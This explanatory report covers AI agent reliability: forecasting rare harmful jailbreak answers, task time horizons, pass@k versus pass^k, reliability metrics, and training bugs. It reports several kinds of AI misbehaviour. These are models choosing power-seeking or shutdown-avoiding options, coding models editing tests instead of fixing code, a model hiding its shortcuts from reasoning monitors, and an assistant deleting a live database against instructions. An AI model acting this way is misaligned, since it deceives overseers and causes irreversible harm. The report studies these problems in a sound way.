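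For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the worst one elicits a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the tenth-worst does so once in a million. Making the requests ten times rarer has then multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, the same factor applies at each further tenfold step, so the exponent falls to about 2.7 for the worst request in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last request would elicit a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time, even though a tester who tried each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

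Jones and colleagues tried this with 100,000 machine-written requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

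They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each request once. This chance can be high even when no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions under many background instructions. They used a small set of instructions to forecast how likely the model would be to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown under the worst instruction in a much larger set. The average error was 5 percentage points.

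A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can still help predict whether a failure will happen at all, but it is too inaccurate to certify that a system meets a target. The line is fitted to only ten points, so chance can easily change its slope. If chance changed the factor in the example from two thirds to three quarters, the forecast for 100,000 requests would drop from 1.7% to 0.6%. Most of the experiments also tracked the probability of one exact harmful answer, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. When the researchers instead sampled complete answers from a small model, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

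Their largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests with what they describe as only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, since a billion requests is a million times more than 1,000, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The method also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, so, like the rule of three, it can fail when users change or attackers adapt.

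### How errors compound over long tasks

If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one mistake makes the whole task fail, the chance of success is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete it 99% of the time, the agent has to get 99.99% of its steps right.

People rarely know how many steps a task has, so METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the model works. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's newer, harder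 tasks.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert a horizon at one success rate into a horizon at another. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon at success rate q is

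T(q) = T(50%) × ln(q) / ln(0.5)

With a 27-hour half-life, the formula gives a horizon of 8.7 hours at 80% success, about 23 minutes at 99% and 2.3 minutes at 99.9%. Each additional nine divides the horizon by about ten. Kinniment and colleagues also found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued and the formula were right, the 99% horizon would reach 27 hours about 22 months after the 50% horizon did.

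### How the formula compares with METR's measurements

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than the formula implies. The formula puts them at about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found them four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), while the formula would give 44 minutes at 80%. The same four-to-six ratio would put the 80% horizon of a model with a 27-hour 50% horizon between about four and a half and seven hours.

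METR doesn't report 99% horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If setup mistakes make 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%.

Even the 50% figures have been uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's older task set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In March 2026, METR corrected a modeling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026).

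In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis. He accepted a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. The best fit for every model had a falling rate. For a given 50% horizon, a model with a falling rate succeeds more often than the old formula predicts on very long tasks and less often on short ones, so the 99% horizon is probably shorter than he had thought.

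How much shorter depends on the choice of curve. METR uses a different one, the log-logistic. Both can match a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long, and they then diverge:

| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
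| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 9 seconds | 32 seconds |

When each curve is fitted separately to METR's data, the gap is much wider. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's. The log-logistic fits slightly better, but he finds the Weibull slightly more plausible in principle and considers the true figure deeply uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI models as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Within that range, a small difference in a model's ability could therefore move its 99% horizon by many minutes.

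### Whether agents really fail less as they go on

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's failure rate fall over time, just as it would if the agent made fewer mistakes as it settled into a task. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing each hour on half its tasks and a 50% chance on the other half. In the first hour, its average failure rate is about 25%. After five hours, nearly all the hard attempts have failed, so the average rate among those still running is below 3%, even though the agent has not improved.

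METR's data contain such a mixture. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance of succeeding on every task. A customer who can tell which tasks belong to the first group may get dependable work from a model with an unimpressive average.

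Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a log-logistic curve can fit equally well whether the failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within each task. This holds if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in most of METR's measurements.

Zhao also tested an assumption behind all these formulas, that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same content. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got them all right in 697 of 800 attempts. When the same 24 steps began a chain of 48, it got them all right in only 573 of 800. Squaring the success rate on the short chain predicts that 76% of attempts would get all 48 steps right, but only 72% were still correct after the first 24.

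The effect was larger with a second model, gpt-oss-20b, on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the best agents, but in this setting p fell as n grew, so p^n overestimated the success rate.

### Agents that correct their own errors

Error correction pushes the other way. The formula p^n treats every mistake as final, but a programmer who introduces a bug can run the tests, see them fail and fix it. If an agent errs on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of those errors in time, its chance of success is

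(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, repairing 90% of the errors raises its chance of success from 37% to 90%. If it can tell when a whole attempt has failed, it can instead start again, and five independent attempts at 37% each give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds.

People seem to benefit from something like this. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, although he noted that mixing the results of strong and weak workers would also flatten the curve. METR's 2025 paper compared failed attempts by older and newer models and found the newer ones much better at adapting after a mistake instead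 of repeating it. The newer models still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback.

Whether an agent can correct an error therefore depends on the task as well as the agent. A coding agent with a good set of tests gets a reliable signal when something breaks, but the airline assistant gets none when it misreads a fare rule, and it may misread the rule again when it checks its answer. Some errors also can't be undone by the time the agent notices them, such as a refund sent to the wrong account.

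## Measuring whether an agent behaves reliably

Repeated attempts help a programmer who has tests to show which attempt worked. But a passenger who asks the airline assistant for a refund gets only one attempt, and the airline needs the assistant to succeed for every passenger.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts, it will succeed at least once 99.999% of the time (1 − 0.1^5), but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time (0.9^5). Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed pass^k. As k grows, pass@k rises toward 100% while pass^k falls toward zero, so a developer who reports only pass@k can make an unreliable agent look nearly perfect.

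An average success rate over many tasks does not show whether an agent always fails on a few tasks or occasionally fails on all of them. If an agent always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten, its pass@5 (at least one success in five runs) and pass^5 (success in all five) are both 90%. If it succeeds 90% of the time on every task, they are 99.999% and 59%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and never. It treats the average success rate as capability and the share of tasks solved on every run as reliability.

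### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the standard estimates are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded.

Both estimates are right on average, but they can be very noisy when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Only one of the 45 groups of eight trials is all successes, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%, which the paper describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. With nine successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with seven it would have been zero.

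A large gap between pass@k and the average success rate means that the agent can solve some tasks but doesn't solve them consistently. Developers may take this as a reason to train the agent further so that it succeeds more often. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what such training will achieve.

### Twelve measures in four groups

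Even pass^k does not measure how an agent fails, how much damage it does or whether it gives any warning. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures that cover these questions, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. These four concerns recur in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

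**Consistency** is about whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs, the variance of the result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The formula is symmetrical, so an agent that fails all five runs also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intended this, because a company can plan around a task that the agent always fails.

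The other consistency measures compare runs by their mix of actions, the order of those actions, and the time and money used. The score for resource use is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of that use divided by its average. If the cost of a run typically varies by half its average, the score is 0.61. Taking the same path every time makes an agent easier to audit but would be a drawback in a brainstorming tool, so Rabanser and colleagues let users leave out the measure of path consistency.

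**Robustness** compares accuracy (the share of tasks the agent gets right) under altered and normal conditions:

robustness = accuracy under altered conditions ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1

The researchers score an agent by the fraction of its original performance that it keeps, calculated separately for tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 10% to 9%.

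**Predictability** depends on how well an agent judges its own work. After each task, the agent rates from 0 to 100 how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures whether those ratings match its success rate. The researchers group tasks with similar ratings and find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighted by group size, and subtract the result from 1. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every task and gets 60% right scores 0.7.

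An agent can be well calibrated and still give no useful warnings. If it claims 60% confidence on every task and gets 60% right, its calibration is perfect, but the airline can't use its ratings to decide which refunds a clerk should check. Discrimination, measured separately, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives about 0.5. The overall predictability score, called the Brier score, reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0.

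**Safety** here means limiting the harm from mistakes, and it excludes deliberate attacks. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, such as the rule that it must verify a customer's identity. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × their average severity)

Rabanser and colleagues define overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits minor violations in 4%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) avoids this by never combining the measures, and recommends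 setting a minimum result for each before testing begins.

### Testing 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues applied the measures to 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service. In its airline tasks, the agent talks to a simulated passenger, changes bookings and issues refunds, and it succeeds only if the database ends up exactly as it should.

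Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues kept only the 26 verified ones. According to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 53% on the full set and 72% on the verified set, and its predictability rose from 0.56 to 0.78. An agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

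The protocol called for five runs of each task. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words. Runs can still differ, partly because a server's calculations vary slightly with its load. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. Other tests changed the format of dates and field names, or made tool calls fail with probability 0.2. GPT-4o also read the transcripts and judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

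The researchers concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. The table compares the oldest model with two recent OpenAI models. The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, and the τ-bench scores come from the university's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

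| Benchmark and measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| τ-bench: outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench: calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| τ-bench: discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| τ-bench: compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| τ-bench: overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
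| GAIA: accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| GAIA: outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GAIA: calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GAIA: discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GAIA: overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Compliance improved most clearly, with Claude 3 Haiku breaking a rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs and GPT-5.5 in 6%. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the average severity for these three models was between 0.6 and 0.7, above the 0.5 weight given to "medium" violations. The average for GPT-5.5 is based on only a handful of violations.

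Calibration also improved, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA. Outcome consistency barely rose on τ-bench, and on GAIA both OpenAI models scored well below the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku. Resource use was also erratic. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for resource consistency on GAIA, which means the resources it used on a task typically varied by about half their average.

Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but the effects of rewording the instructions varied widely. On GAIA, scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. A reworded GAIA question may lead an agent to run a different web search, whereas the airline tasks leave it fewer ways to go wrong.

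### How the choice of measures affects the result

The gain in consistency is small partly because of how the score is calculated. An agent that almost always fails scores as very consistent. As its accuracy improves toward 50%, its results tend to become more mixed, and its consistency score tends to fall until its accuracy rises well above 50%. On GAIA, four agents share the highest outcome consistency, 0.84. Three of them are among the four most accurate agents, and the other is Claude 3 Haiku, which got 12.9% right.

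The τ-bench protocol called for five runs of each task, but the published scores fit three. Three runs of the 26 tasks make 78 attempts, and 62 successes give the published accuracy of 79.5%. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that figure. If there were three runs, the consistency scores imply that GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on five tasks, and that Claude 3 Haiku did so on seven. The improvement in consistency is therefore a difference of two tasks, which could easily be chance.

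The same scores imply a large improvement in pass^3. GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks on all three runs, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most three. Among the tasks that each model solved at least once, GPT-5.5 solved nearly 80% every time and Claude 3 Haiku at most 30%. An airline that wants its refunds handled correctly every time would rightly consider GPT-5.5 far more reliable. GPT-5.5 still solved more tasks at least once (23 or 24) than it solved every time, but this gap between capability and reliability has narrowed a great deal on this benchmark.

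Higher accuracy can also raise an agent's calibration score even if the agent hasn't become any better at judging itself. Rabanser and colleagues found that every model was overconfident on τ-bench. Claude 3 Haiku's score implies that it reported about 88% confidence on average but got only 20.5% of tasks right. If a later model reported the same confidence and got 79.5% right, it would score about 0.92, slightly more than GPT-5.5 did. Discrimination is better evidence of how well an agent judges itself, because an agent that gives every task the same confidence rating can't raise its discrimination score by becoming more accurate.

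Rabanser and colleagues also report that agents choose similar actions from run to run but vary the order, which they see as a weakness in planning. However, the score for order can never exceed the score for the mix of actions, because two runs with different mixes must also differ as sequences. The size of the difference may still be informative. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for the mix and 0.53 for the order.

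### Weaknesses in the tests

The tool-failure test was much gentler than its failure probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software itself retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so the agent encounters a failure in about 2% of its calls. High scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents can handle a serious outage.

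The researchers turned off randomness where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change that setting, so these models ran at its default value. Some of the newer models' inconsistency may also come from this difference. Rabanser and colleagues caution that people who need randomness to get a model's best accuracy may see less consistency than the tests found.

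Each benchmark used only one harness, and a different one might have changed the results considerably. Princeton University's *HAL* leaderboard reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better on another benchmark, CORE-Bench, when it ran in Claude Code instead of Princeton's harness, especially after the team corrected some grading errors by hand.

The researchers fixed faults in the GAIA harness before the final paper. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that agents could find the answers in a file or on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. A missing software component also made agents fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet. A fault like that lowers accuracy but raises consistency, because the agent fails every time. The team also corrected its consistency formula, which had given every task with mixed results a score of zero.

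The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, and the researchers leave validation by people to future work. GPT-4o is much older than the best agents it judged, so it may miss subtle violations. The number of tasks is another limitation. Rabanser and colleagues say their measures could have exposed the weakness that led an AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, to delete a live database despite instructions not to. That is plausible if the assistant often ignored such instructions, but 78 test runs would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

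### Whether greater capability makes reliability work unnecessary

A skeptic might argue that agents will become reliable as they become more capable, so nobody needs to measure or improve reliability separately. An agent that gets everything right is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. They say current models are far from that on realistic tasks, and they expect the gap to last because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can behave very differently.

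Their data support that last point. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 got 62.8% of tasks right with an outcome consistency of 0.60, while another agent got 68.5% right with a consistency of 0.84. GPT-5.5 therefore succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for at least two fifths of the tasks, compared with about a quarter at most for the other agent. A customer who compared only the agents' accuracy would miss most of the difference.

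Greater capability eventually forces an agent to be more consistent. If its average accuracy a is above 50%, its outcome consistency across many runs is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is only 0.07 at GPT-5.5's accuracy on GAIA, but it is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. The improvement in pass^3 on τ-bench also came with higher accuracy, and there is no sign in the data that it needed a separate effort.

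The reply about harder benchmarks is less convincing for a company whose tasks stay the same. Airline refunds don't get harder each year, so a model that struggles with the newest benchmark may handle them very well. But companies tend to give agents longer and harder tasks as the agents' time horizons grow, which brings back the failures that greater capability had removed.

A stronger reply is that a benchmark can look nearly solved long before an agent is reliable enough to use without supervision. The airline in the earlier example could accept one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations. An agent that is right 99% of the time would make 100 times as many mistakes, even though its outcome consistency would be at least 0.96. Better models may eventually close that gap too, but a test with 26 or 165 tasks can't show when they have.

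Rabanser and colleagues tested no models from the second half of 2026, and evidence about those is sparse. *DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, with tasks grouped as "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equaled its pass@3, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at a task or failed on all three. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on "stop" tasks than on "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on "go" tasks.

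On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best scored 11%. The paper found that these failures recurred across attempts. The skeptic has a point about these tasks, since the agents seem to lack a skill. Making them more consistent would not help until they acquire it.

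## Preventing engineering errors during training

An agent that lacks a skill usually has to learn it through further training, and a mistake in the training code can teach it something else instead. Bugs in ordinary software often cause a crash or a visibly wrong result, but a training run with a bug may finish on schedule and produce a fluent model that does not behave as its developers intended.

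### How a reward signal shapes a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then adjust its behavior, often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and code assigns each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Each scored attempt is called an episode. The training program then changes the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

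Suppose an airline trains its assistant to calculate refunds, but the reward code compares each refund with the fare before tax instead of the full price. For a $200 fare with $30 in tax, the correct refund of $230 scores 0 and a refund of $200 scores 1. The code doesn't crash, because any number is a valid reward. The assistant learns to underpay passengers, and its average reward rises steadily, so the training appears to be working. A more capable model would probably learn the wrong rule faster.

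### The flipped sign of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to write positive, happy continuations of fiction passages. People picked the best continuation from each set of four. A separate reward model learned to predict their choices, and its score r served as the reward.

A model trained on r alone drifts into gibberish that the reward model happens to score highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

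R = r − β × ln(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training works perfectly, each continuation ends up with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β).

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. Most likely, the first reversal applied to the whole of R, which turned the penalty into a bonus for drifting, and the second turned it back into a penalty. The model then favored continuations in proportion to ρ × e^(−r/β), so it still wrote natural English, but training pushed it toward the lowest scores.

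The instructions had told the labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. An invented example with β = 1 shows how completely a change of sign can reverse the result:

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Correct training | Flipped sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 90% | 31% | 4% |
| Cheerful | +3 | 9.9% | 69% | 0.02% |
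| Explicit | −10 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 96% |

If gibberish also scored −10 but started with a probability of one in a trillion, the flipped run would raise that probability only to about one in a billion. The penalty was a safeguard against bad output, but it therefore made this failure worse by keeping the text readable.

The researchers were asleep during the run, so they discovered the problem only after training had finished. In the project's online experiments, labelers kept rating new samples while the model trained. Labelers in such a run would have seen the text getting worse, and by giving it low ratings as instructed, they would have taught the reward model more precisely what to score low. The online software paused training if too few labels had arrived, but labelers could not pause it themselves. Ziegler and colleagues suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker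 halt the production line.

The same project also had a failure that wasn't caused by a coding error. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, and labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time for the articles and 96% for the posts. But the model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences. The researchers hadn't meant to reward copying, but they suspected that some labelers checked mainly for it because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

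### Rewards that depend on a model's written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of misbehavior, such as a coding model's plan to edit a failing test instead of fixing the program. If the reward code penalizes reasoning that contains such a plan, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer editing tests or by editing them without mentioning it.

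Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

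If the signs in the solutions are a fair count of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. An engineer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the reward code had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This is good evidence, though from a single comparison, that rewarding or penalizing the reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that it caused the 26% rise, since reinforcement learning can encourage shortcuts even when the reward code has no access to the reasoning.

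Anthropic mistakenly exposed the reasoning of several models to its reward code during training, and went on to use those models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI safety organization Redwood Research criticized the company in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. That paper describes a separate error that exposed reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. It also cites the earlier Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning was exposed apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Testing the code would not have caught the Opus 4 case, because the code did not violate any agreed rule.

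Accidentally giving the reward code access to a model's reasoning does less harm than deliberately penalizing the reasoning, if the code mostly ignores it. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but guesses that these accidents are not the main reason. It suggests a likelier cause is that the models sometimes do their thinking in the final answer, which training does score. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on reading the reasoning. The accidents still make it harder to interpret reasoning that never mentions misbehavior, because the model may have learned not to mention it.

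### Chips that stop and chips that miscalculate

Hardware faults also interrupt large training runs. "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" (Meta, 2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run stopped about every three hours, which works out to one interruption per chip every six years or so. At that rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

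Teams limit the lost work by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model and the state of its training. If each save takes C minutes, the team saves every T minutes, and interruptions come every M minutes on average, then

share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M)

The second term accounts for the work lost to each interruption, which is half an interval on average. The loss is smallest when T = √(2CM). If each save takes one minute and interruptions come every three hours, the team should save about every 19 minutes and will lose roughly 10% of its time, not counting restarts. If interruptions come every half hour, it should save about every 8 minutes and will lose about 26%.

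A chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault known as silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most such faults in large runs to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after prolonged stress, so a chip may pass a routine test and still return wrong numbers later.

The size of the error depends on which part of the number is corrupted. Computers store a number somewhat like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, changing the last binary digit of 0.01 alters it by less than 1%, but changing the leading bit of its exponent multiplies it by about 10^38. During training, many chips calculate proposed changes to the parameters, called gradients, and the system averages them. A small error on one chip barely changes the average, but an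 enormous one can ruin the update for every chip.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some faults caused visible damage, either invalid values that spread through later calculations or brief spikes in the loss (the model's training error) and in the size of the gradients. Others caused hidden damage, leaving the parameters permanently different. The researchers built a detector for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest training step whenever it flagged one, which limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

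Training errors are harder to detect when the loss looks normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* reports that faulty hardware can push a model's parameters away from their correct values while its loss stays much the same. The resulting model isn't necessarily worse, since two healthy runs that start from different random numbers also end with different parameters. But a developer can't tell from the loss alone whether the corruption did any harm.

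Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, looked for the calculations that most need protection from faults. While the model processed text, lasting damage came mainly from faults in the calculations that decide which earlier words it attends to. While it worked backwards to calculate gradients, the location of a fault mattered less than the exponents of the numbers involved. The researchers repeated the vulnerable attention calculations, monitored for abnormal growth in the signal and rescaled the gradients. These protections kept training close to a fault-free run and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. The tests used deliberately injected faults and models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest runs.

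### When training and serving code disagree

Hardware that works correctly can still give different results for the same sum, because rounding depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. Programs that divide a calculation differently among chips add the numbers in different orders, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same word.

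In reinforcement learning, developers often generate the model's attempts with fast serving software and calculate the updates with separate training software. The calculation may treat the attempts as if they had been generated with the training software's probabilities. Suppose the two programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% per token, sometimes higher and sometimes lower at random. Over an answer of 10,000 tokens, the differences mostly cancel, and the probability of the whole answer is typically off by about 10%. If the differences are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of about 22,000, and the update may be much too large or move the model in a poor direction.

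### Matching checks to errors

No single check would have caught all of these errors, and some obvious ones would have given false reassurance.

| Error | Check likely to catch it | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped sign in 2019 | Scoring known good and bad answers | A chart of the flipped reward |
| Labelers who favored copying | Expert review of sample summaries | The same labelers' preferences |
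| Google's training on reasoning | Changing only the reasoning and scoring again | A count of words about shortcuts |
| Anthropic's 8% exposure | The same rescoring test, or an audit of 100 episodes | The overall reward curve |
| Large hardware error | An alert on spikes in the gradients | A routine chip test before the run |
| Small hardware error | Repeating a step on another machine | The loss curve |
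| Training and serving mismatch | Comparing both programs' probabilities for the same text | Testing either program alone |

A very simple test could have caught the 2019 error. An engineer would give the reward code one cheerful passage and one explicit passage, then check that the cheerful one gets the higher reward. The test would have to check the final reward sent to the training program, because the reward model's own scores were correct.

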